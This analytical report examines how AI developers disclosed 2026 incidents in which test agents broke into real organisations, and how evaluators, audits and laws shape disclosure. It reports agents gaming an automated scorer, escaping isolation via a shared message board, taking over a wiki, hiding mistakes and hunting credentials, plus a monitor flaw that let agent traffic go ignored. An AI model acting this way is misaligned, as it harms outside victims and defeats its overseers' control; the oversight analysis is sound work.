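In the running example, a clean result lowers the probability of a hazard to 7%. If the developer then adds tools that have a 5% chance of making a harmless system hazardous, the probability rises to about 12%. Two more such additions would raise it above the original 20%. The published result would be the same, so a reader who didn't know about the additions couldn't tell that it no longer justified the same confidence.

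## What did the 2026 testing incidents show about disclosure?

Outsiders can't easily tell when an incident report is missing, because it has no expected date and they don't know that there is anything to report. A missing system card is easier to notice because the card normally comes out with its model. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google turned out to have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Enough information has since come out to compare when each company learned of its incidents with when it told the public.

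### Who disclosed what, and when

The first announcement came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

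According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw early signs in late May, when an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. Dye's model assumes that a manager either has the news or doesn't, but in a large company, one team can see a warning that never reaches the people who decide what to publish.

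Anthropic started its log review two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had not known that its test machines were online, and on 30 July it disclosed three break-ins. Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. So Meta and Google probably learned of their own incidents because Anthropic had searched its logs.

Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. The Information, a technology news site, had broken the story earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google did not confirm until 18 September that Gemini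 had entered three companies' systems in May.

Other OpenAI incidents did not involve Irregular. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki, and that the company admitted an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after others had reported it. An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and OpenAI reported the incident to the government on 10 September.

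| Incident | Developer knew by | Public on | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's report of the attack |
| Anthropic: three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own log review |
| OpenAI: a website | Late July | 4 August | Anthropic's account of the same fault |
| Meta: an outside service | Late July | 5 August | A news report the same day |
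| OpenAI: German wiki | Some time before the researchers' report | 4 September | The researchers' report |
| Google: three companies | Late July | 18 September | Questions from a newspaper |

Only Anthropic and, in the website case, OpenAI went public before someone else had revealed at least part of the story.

Four of the six rows also share a cause, one supplier's badly configured test environment. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that this shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would have been evidence of what models can do. Outsiders who counted the four announcements as independent evidence would have overestimated how often models break into real systems.

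### Searching old logs

Anthropic published enough about its July review for outsiders to estimate how likely a smaller review would have been to find the incidents. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs at random and recognised every break-in it read, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. To reach the running example's 70%, it would have needed to read about 26,000. A developer that spot-checks its logs and finds nothing has therefore learned very little about whether events this rare occurred.

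Reviewers also do better when they know what to look for. Anthropic searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet because OpenAI's models had just done so. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to improve the automated monitor it ran over its models' past reasoning. One developer's disclosure can therefore help another find similar incidents, even if it puts no pressure on anyone. But a search modelled on the last incident may easily miss incidents of a different kind.

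### What Google's silence could mean in August

By 5 August, outsiders knew that three developers' models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Google had said nothing. It might have been unaffected, whether or not it had checked. It might have been affected without knowing, or it might have known and kept quiet.

In the running example, silence is bad news because developers with clean results usually publish them. A company that has had no incident usually doesn't announce the fact, so silence about incidents can be mildly reassuring. Suppose an outsider who knew that Irregular also tested Google's models put the chance of a Gemini break-in at 50%. Let a be the probability that an affected developer would have disclosed by late August, and u the probability that an unaffected one would have announced a clean review. Then

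P(affected | silence) = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − u)]

| Chance that an affected developer discloses (a) | u = 0% | u = 60% | u = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| 60% | 29% | 50% | 80% |

A developer's silence should lower outsiders' suspicion if affected developers are more likely to speak than unaffected ones, and should not change it if both are equally likely to speak. In August, affected developers were probably more likely to speak, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all admitted break-ins and developers did not customarily announce clean reviews. An outsider who reasoned correctly would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about Google by becoming less suspicious of it.

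Irregular's public comments could have added to the false reassurance. On 5 August it said there were "no current open issues", according to The Straits Times. Irregular may have meant that it had fixed the fault, but readers could easily have concluded that no more break-ins remained to be disclosed.

If developers had customarily announced clean reviews, outsiders would have had more reason to treat silence as a warning, as in the right-hand column. Developers have some reason to avoid this custom, because a review can miss incidents, which would make a clean announcement false. Anthropic's July review, for example, missed a fourth break-in, which the company had to report in August.

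### Google's reason, and the case against it

Google told The Wall Street Journal that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which security researchers find weaknesses and report them to the affected organisations. Google had notified the three companies and the federal authorities. 24 Chasa's *ИИ "Джемини" е проникнал в 3 компании при тестове за сигурност* reports that Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, said her team had long reported problems it found in other people's systems, even ones as simple as a weak password.

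On this view, the people who could fix the weaknesses already had the information. The public would have gained little, since Anthropic had already described the fault in the tests. Publicity might also have drawn attackers to companies with poor passwords.

But the information was useful to more than the three companies. Customers, regulators and other developers have to judge how Google's models behave, and they can learn as much about that from a harmless break-in as from a harmful one. OpenAI had accepted this principle two days before Google's confirmation. Its new reporting rules allow an incident to qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The bug bounty comparison also leaves out consent. Companies that run bounties invite researchers to look for flaws, but nobody had invited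 Gemini. Outsiders also had only Google's word that the model stopped and did no damage, because Google named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He was talking about OpenAI and the German wiki, but Google's seven weeks of silence illustrate the point at least as well.

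Google's argument is a good reason to withhold the victims' names and the details of their weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that the break-ins happened. If outsiders know that a company publishes only harmful incidents, they can take its silence to mean that it knows of none. But Google explained its reasoning only when it confirmed the break-ins, so outsiders could not have read its silence that way in August.

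Google also had good news that it didn't publish. Anthropic had reported that its model Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped. Publishing this might have improved Google's standing with outsiders who already suspected a break-in. Its silence makes more sense if it expected most people to assume that there had been no break-in.

### Do disclosures encourage more disclosures?

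In Kartik and colleagues' model of several senders, how one sender's openness affects another depends on whether disclosing or concealing is costly. If neither is costly, a second sender does not change what the first discloses.

Suppose a developer privately thinks there is a 60% chance that its system is safe. If it stays silent, outsiders will put the chance at 70%, but someone may find out what it concealed, and that risk is as bad for the developer as a 10-point drop in outsiders' estimate. Silence and publishing are then both worth 60 points to it. Now suppose an independent evaluator will apply the test from the running example to the system and publish the result. The developer expects the result to move outsiders towards its own, lower estimate, to 64% on average. Silence is now worth only 54 points, so the developer publishes.

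If publishing is the choice that carries a penalty, the undecided developer is one whose system is more likely to be safe than outsiders would assume from its silence. Suppose it believes its system has a 70% chance of being safe, outsiders would assume 60% after silence, and it would lose 10 points by publishing. Both choices are again worth 60. But the developer expects the evaluator to raise outsiders' estimate to about 66% on average, without any penalty to itself, so it stays silent.

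More disclosure by one sender therefore leads others to disclose more when concealment is costly, but less when disclosure is costly. Kartik and colleagues show that this holds whether the senders want outsiders to believe the same thing or opposite things. When disclosure is costly, adding a sender or lowering everyone's disclosure costs can leave the decision maker worse off overall.

By 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI again and Meta had all reported break-ins. Irregular had notified its affected clients at about the same time, so they would have had something to announce then whatever the others did. That is a simpler explanation for the timing than fear of exposure, although the victims, Irregular or a journalist could have exposed any developer that kept quiet, and each announcement gave journalists a better idea of where to look next.

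Google fits the case of costly disclosure better. By August, developers could see what admitting a break-in might lead to, because a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, The Straits Times reports. Google had also made public silence less risky by privately telling the victims and the authorities, who could no longer accuse it of hiding the incidents from them. It also looked better by comparison while its rivals were admitting break-ins. The model leaves out this advantage because the model concerns beliefs about one shared question.

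The model also assumes that senders report simultaneously and that their evidence is independent given the truth. In 2026 the developers reported one after another, and four of the incidents came from one fault. The sequence of announcements is therefore weak evidence for either version. Still, Google did not publish within seven weeks despite the threat of exposure, which suggests it thought exposure unlikely or did not much fear it.

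### OpenAI's reporting rules

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six earlier cases. These included models that hid their mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

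- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will publish it within 12.
- Larger investigations will take longer. This track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

These deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's past delays. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates for the earlier cases, including at least three on 25 May and one on 9 August. OpenAI had known about some of them for 114 days and about the most recent for 38 when it disclosed them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*,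 so OpenAI was not unusually slow.

However, the short deadlines may not apply to the incidents outsiders most want to hear about. Every break-in in the table involved a third party, so most would probably have gone on the slowest track. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before such an investigation ends, but that security and legal obligations can delay the details.

A published rule makes silence easier to interpret. If OpenAI follows its framework and reports nothing for several months, outsiders can infer that its staff flagged nothing the reviewers thought worth disclosing, apart from cases still under investigation. They can't infer that nothing happened, because the reviewers work for OpenAI and staff can't flag what they haven't noticed. They also can't treat the first six cases as a full list, because CNA reports that OpenAI said these did not cover all the misbehaviour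 it knew of, or the full range and severity.

### The incidents that nobody has reported

Outsiders can count only the incidents that surfaced. Google's break-ins and the German wiki are the clearest cases in which a developer knew about an incident and kept quiet until outsiders raised it. If outsiders expose one in four such cases, about six more would still be hidden, and if they expose half, about two would be. Nobody knows the actual rate of exposure, and two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

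The average known delay is also misleadingly short. It includes Google's seven weeks because that incident was eventually disclosed, but it leaves out any incident that a developer is still hiding. Neither calculation includes incidents that no one has detected.

Comparing companies by their number of known incidents is risky for the same reason. OpenAI has the longest list, partly because outside researchers and journalists found some of its incidents and because it published six cases itself. A developer with no known incidents may have safer models, but it may also have searched less or drawn less attention from outsiders.

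## Can outside evaluators vouch for an investigation?

A developer can't prove that it searched well just by describing its own search, because it decides what goes into the description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this in September 2026 when he wrote of his company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

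An outside evaluator can confirm things that a developer can't credibly claim on its own: that an investigation took place, how much access and time the investigators had, what they found, and what was cut from the report. But the evaluator is more credible than the developer only if it has less to gain from a clean result, which depends on who pays it, who gives it access, and who controls what it publishes.

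An evaluator can check the developer's tests or run its own. Suppose, as before, that outsiders think half of all searches are cursory, so a clean report leaves them with a 12% probability of a hazard. If an evaluator confirms that the search was thorough, that probability falls to 7%. If the evaluator knows nothing about the developer's search but runs an independent test with a detection power of 40%, a clean result lowers the probability from 12% to 8%. A fairly weak second test can therefore reassure outsiders almost as much as a confirmation, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same hazards as the developer's tests.

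### Short tests before release

Most outside evaluators run their own tests on a version of the model that the developer lets them query before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model and train it further.

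Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues expect that deeper access and more time would reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. Black-box tests can still be useful if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra.

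The testing firm Irregular counts AI developers among its clients. It found less hacking ability in Astra than OpenAI did, and OpenAI published Irregular's result in its system card. Readers of such a card can't tell whether the developer left out other findings by the evaluator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

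### Government institutes

The government funds the UK institute, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to test a model before release. In the institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, which OpenAI's own test had not revealed. Anyone who had read only OpenAI's result would have been too confident, although the two tests differed.

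Governments can also have their own reasons to withhold results. The Chinese institute CAICT, for example, publishes most of its findings without naming the model. Many reports also leave out how the evaluator got access or on what terms, and public funding doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will disclose this.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a hacking test, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

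The test's designers had accidentally included tasks that no agent could solve in the permitted way. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Readers also need to know the conditions under which METR reached these conclusions. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to report them. An audit card covers six topics, and throughout it the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. METR published enough to fill in much of one:

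| Topic | What an audit card records | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher |
| Scope | What they evaluated and why, and what would make the findings obsolete | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July |
| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the results | AI agents analysed about 1,300 transcripts, with human spot checks |
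| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing and funding | Six days on site and talks with nine researchers, but no use of the main model involved |
| Integrity | How the auditors got the job and who paid them | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Review | Independent checks, a summary and a way to request corrections | Comments from OpenAI before publication |

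Few earlier reports would have filled in as much. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each topic. The scores measure how much the evaluators disclosed, not how well they did the work. The average was 1.25 for scope but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Three earlier METR reports got zero for integrity, as did government institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, even though the institutes' reports had some of the highest overall scores.

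OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The agreement also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR also did not examine the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, or how they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full inquiry would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which METR thought could take weeks or months. Its six-day investigation therefore supports conclusions about what the agents did that week, but not about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

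OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. For example, METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited it to 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It also stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions it had noted. Such a statement makes a broad right to redact less dangerous, because the evaluator can't describe the report as complete if the developer has cut an important finding.

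METR worked under nearly the opposite terms on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't always tell where material was missing.

### Evaluators with a permanent desk

An evaluator who works inside a company can find faults that no test of the model alone would reveal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitor ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some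 agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted them to be able to assess whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information and other parties' secrets, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

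OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that "we will do the same" and that more information would follow soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Altman promised employee-like access, but only Amodei said it would be ongoing.

There is little evidence of progress. *Embedded Assessments* appeared after the pledges but describes only two completed engagements, METR's at Anthropic and at OpenAI, both from before September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Outsiders could check the September pledges more easily if each company named its evaluators, published the terms and committed to a reporting schedule. *Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed reports at least once a quarter. Outsiders would then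 know when a report was late, which they can't know about incident reports.

Someone also has to pay for outside evaluation. METR took no fee from OpenAI for its six days of work, but permanent teams at several companies would cost far more. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the findings.

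### Formal audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They define four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out any deception that would materially change their conclusions. In January 2026, the researchers put the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible, so auditors still can't certify that a developer has hidden nothing important.

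A company that pays its auditor can look for one that is likely to be lenient. If it could hire three and publish only the most favorable report, that would be much like repeating a test until the result came out clean. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to prevent this, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Under their proposal, the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would see the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version.

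METR has done work close to an audit by reviewing a developer's own risk report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. An outsider who heard only that METR agreed with the conclusion would not know that it had doubts about the developer's reasoning.

### What a blocked report reveals

*Embedded Assessments* compares several publication rules. The evaluators could publish a full report, publish one from which the developer has removed sensitive details, or report only to the developer. Or the agreement could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but not of the engagement's purpose and dates.

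The table applies these rules to the running example. It shows the probability outsiders should assign to a hazard if the developer repairs nothing and outsiders know how developers use each rule.

| Publication rule | If the evaluators found nothing | If the evaluators found the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, or one with only sensitive details removed | 7% | 100% |
| Private report, agreed beforehand | 20% | 20% |
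| Exit clause, used only to block findings of a hazard | 7% | 100% |
| Exit clause, also used to block 10% of clean reports | 7% if published, 65% if blocked | 65% |
| Exit clause, also used to block 30% of clean reports | 7% if published, 40% if blocked | 40% |

Because outsiders know that an investigation took place, they can infer more from a blocked report than from ordinary silence. How much more depends on how often developers block reports that found no problems. A developer with a right to redact should rarely need to do this, because it can ask for trade secrets or security details to be removed and still let the conclusion be published. If a developer had that right and blocked the report anyway, outsiders should treat the blocking as strong evidence of bad news.

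Real findings usually fall somewhere between "hazard" and "no hazard". Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed METR to publish embarrassing weaknesses. If either company later blocked a report, outsiders could reasonably suspect something worse than the weaknesses it had already allowed METR to publish.

*Embedded Assessments* suggests that an exit clause could make developers more willing to take part. In the running example, the clause has this effect only if outsiders misread a blocked report. If everyone reads it correctly, the developer averages 0.80V with or without the clause, where V is the value of full trust. If half of the audience ignores a blocked report, the clause raises the average to 0.86V. Real developers may also value the clause as protection against a finding they consider wrong. If the clause persuades a developer to accept an assessment it would otherwise have refused, the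 developer may fix a hazard that the public never hears about.

If a report is private by prior agreement, outsiders' probability of the hazard stays at 20%, unless the choice of privacy is itself informative, as it can be. In the earlier example, half of developers privately put the hazard at 35% and the other half at 5%. If only the worried developers insisted on privacy, outsiders should put the probability at 35% for those developers, even though they learn nothing from the assessment. Similarly, *Embedded Assessments* warns that developers may commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. OpenAI had less to lose when it invited METR because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

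### Can evaluators be blunt, and can they see enough?

Evaluators that depend on developers to invite them have a reason to go easy on those developers. METR acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

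Clean reports would still be informative if evaluators were occasionally lenient. If evaluators turned one in ten findings of a hazard into a clean report, the probability of a hazard after a clean report would rise from 7% to about 8%, or to 14% if they did so half the time. Permanent evaluators may be under more pressure because they work beside the people they assess. *Embedded Assessments* suggests rotating them, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors.

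An evaluator's choice of tests also affects the result, which may be why Irregular and OpenAI reached different results on Astra. An evaluator that gains nothing from a clean result has less reason than a developer to choose a weak test, but it may still prefer tests that are cheap or suit its expertise. If it published its list of tests before starting, readers could at least see which ones it dropped. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's.

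The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may miss evidence they aren't shown. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The additional evidence changed METR's understanding. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

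METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. In other investigations, evaluators could also check one set of records against another that the developer would have to alter separately. But OpenAI supplied both sets, and METR couldn't access OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, the agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that hosted the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered much but couldn't rule it out.

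METR had more material than three people could read in six days, so it left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The analysis agents made errors that METR took some time to notice, and they often adopted the attacking agents' view of their own actions. METR saw no case where the analysis agents lied, but it isn't confident it would have noticed.

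## Does a duty to disclose yield more information or less testing?

An invited evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show it. A government can instead order developers to publish their test results. But a developer that has to publish bad results has less reason to run tests that might produce them, so outsiders may get complete reports of very few tests.

### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

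Suppose in the running example the law requires developers to publish every result they have but lets them decide whether to test. If everyone obeys, a silent developer has no results, so outsiders still put the probability of safety at 80%. The developer then earns 0.80V, where V is again the value of complete trust. As with an overt investigation, testing also earns an average of 0.80V before subtracting its cost, so a developer motivated only by reputation doesn't test, however little the test costs.

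Under a duty to publish, outsiders can infer from a developer's silence that it never tested, even if they can't observe the testing. Without the duty, a developer has almost no way to prove that it didn't test, and a test is worth between 0.11V and 0.80V to it.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) made an early version of this argument about product quality. Their model assumes that testing is free and that nobody can use the result to improve the product, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) explain in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. If disclosure is voluntary, unraveling leads sellers to test and reveal what they find. If sellers must reveal every result, not testing no longer looks suspicious, so sellers may choose not to test, and buyers can learn less than they would under voluntary disclosure.

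### Why sellers may test too much without a duty

More testing isn't always better when tests cost money. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that only lets someone learn a fact sooner from information that lets someone raise the value of the thing for sale. He concluded that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that society does better if they have to disclose it. Requiring buyers to disclose can make society worse off, because a buyer who had to tell a landowner about oil under a field would have little reason to pay for the survey.

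Sellers overspend on investigation because part of their gain is relief from suspicion, which benefits nobody else. In the running example, developers that all test because outsiders expect it gain nothing on average, so if nobody can act on the results, the money spent on tests is wasted. A seller that must disclose is hurt by bad results as well as helped by good ones, so it can expect to gain only if the information is useful to someone. Shavell's seller also has all the bargaining power and can charge for the full value of the information, so it investigates exactly when the investigation is worth its cost.

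Shavell assumes that buyer and seller know equally little at the start, an assumption Bar-Gill and Porat drop. In their example, a homeowner suspects from experience that there is water under her house and could hire a surveyor to check. Under mandatory disclosure, some sellers investigate only to distinguish themselves from sellers with worse houses. Some sellers with bad houses avoid investigating so that buyers can't tell their houses from better ones.

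The same thing can happen in the earlier example, where half of developers privately put the hazard at 5% and half at 35%. Under a duty to publish, if a test costs 0.20V, only the developers at 5% test. The duty therefore discourages testing where a test is most likely to find something, though outsiders can infer from a developer's silence that it put the hazard at 35%.

### Polinsky and Shavell's comparison

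Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked which of the two disclosure rules leaves society better off. In their model, many firms each sell a different product, and at first nobody knows how much harm it will do. Each firm can pay to learn the expected harm exactly and can then prove it to consumers. The cost varies between firms, and when a firm discloses nothing, consumers can't tell whether it paid to find out. In the basic version, firms owe nothing for the harm they cause.

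For example, suppose 10 million people would each buy at most one unit of a product, and their valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $10. The product costs nothing to make, and its expected harm is equally likely to be $0 or $4 per unit. If buyers know the harm, the firm can earn $25 million from a harmless product and $9 million from a harmful one, or $17 million on average. If nobody knows, buyers allow for a harm of $2 and the firm earns $16 million.

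Under mandatory disclosure, a test is therefore worth $1 million to the firm, because the firm can adjust its price to the result, which the developer in the running example can't do. Buyers gain another $0.5 million on average. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, so the test is worth $4.5 million to it if buyers expect no firm to test and $8 million if they expect every firm to.

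If the test costs $1.2 million, the firm runs it only under the voluntary rule, and the firm and its buyers are together $0.3 million better off. If it costs $3 million, the firm still runs it under the voluntary rule, but the firm and its buyers together lose $1.5 million. Voluntary disclosure can therefore correct a shortage of testing or cause too much of it.

Every firm in this example pays the same for a test, so under the voluntary rule they all test, and consumers can infer that a silent firm's product is harmful. In the full model, some firms find testing too expensive, so consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm skipped the test or got bad news. Some consumers then buy products they would have refused if they had known the risk. Others refuse products from untested firms because the silence leads them to overestimate the risk. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be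 better overall, but say they found no simple condition for telling which.

### How much testing can a duty afford to lose?

Developers have reasons to test besides reputation, such as fixing what they find, so a duty to publish would probably reduce testing without ending it. The table shows, for the running example, how much testing can disappear before outsiders know less than they did without the duty. It measures knowledge by the average squared error of outsiders' estimates and assumes that, without a duty, developers publish all clean results and hide all findings.

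| Share that test if disclosure is voluntary | Share that must still test under a duty for outsiders to know as much |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% |

Suppose half of 1,000 developers test voluntarily and 70 of them find a hazard. Without a duty to disclose, outsiders can't tell those 70 from the 500 that never tested. A duty reveals which developers found a hazard, so outsiders would learn as much as before even if only about 120 developers tested. If all 1,000 already test voluntarily, outsiders can infer a hazard from silence, so any drop in testing under a duty would leave them with less information. The AI industry is probably closer to the top row, at least if one counts the many developers that publish nothing about safety.

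However, the public also cares about whether hazards get fixed. If developers repair every hazard they find, 500 tests lead to 70 repairs and 120 tests lead to only about 17. Outsiders would be equally well informed in both cases, but many more of the released systems would be dangerous with 120 tests.

Bar-Gill and Porat find that when only the buyer can make repairs, a seller's investigation is largely wasted under voluntary disclosure, because the seller hides the bad news that would have prompted a repair. But if the seller can invest before the sale, voluntary disclosure can be the better rule because it leads to more investigation. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add safeguards without telling anyone, but it can't patch other companies' software or prepare hospitals for an attack. This suggests that the case for a duty to disclose is stronger for hazards that outsiders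 have to guard against.

### Requiring the test as well

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, it should also require them to disclose what they find. In the running example, a duty to test would prevent developers from avoiding bad news by not testing. But they could still choose a weak test that almost always finds no problem, and truthfully report that they had obeyed the law.

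A regulator can specify the test, but then it has to know what the test should cover. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of gaps in American product rules. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic. Fixed requirements are likely to go out of date faster for AI models, whose abilities and tools change every few months.

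### What four laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they assess such risks.

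A developer therefore has to run any test it promises in its framework, so it has less to run if it promises less. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to report staff hours, computing or elicitation. The text doesn't expressly cover tests outside the framework, but concealing a bad result from such a test might break the separate ban on materially misleading statements. Smaller companies that have trained a model of this size have to publish only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

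Article 55 of the EU AI Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. Companies can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for sending a detailed report to the EU's AI Office. The report covers the methods and resources behind the tests, so this regime comes closest of the four to requiring companies to disclose their testing effort, but the details go to the regulator and not to the public.

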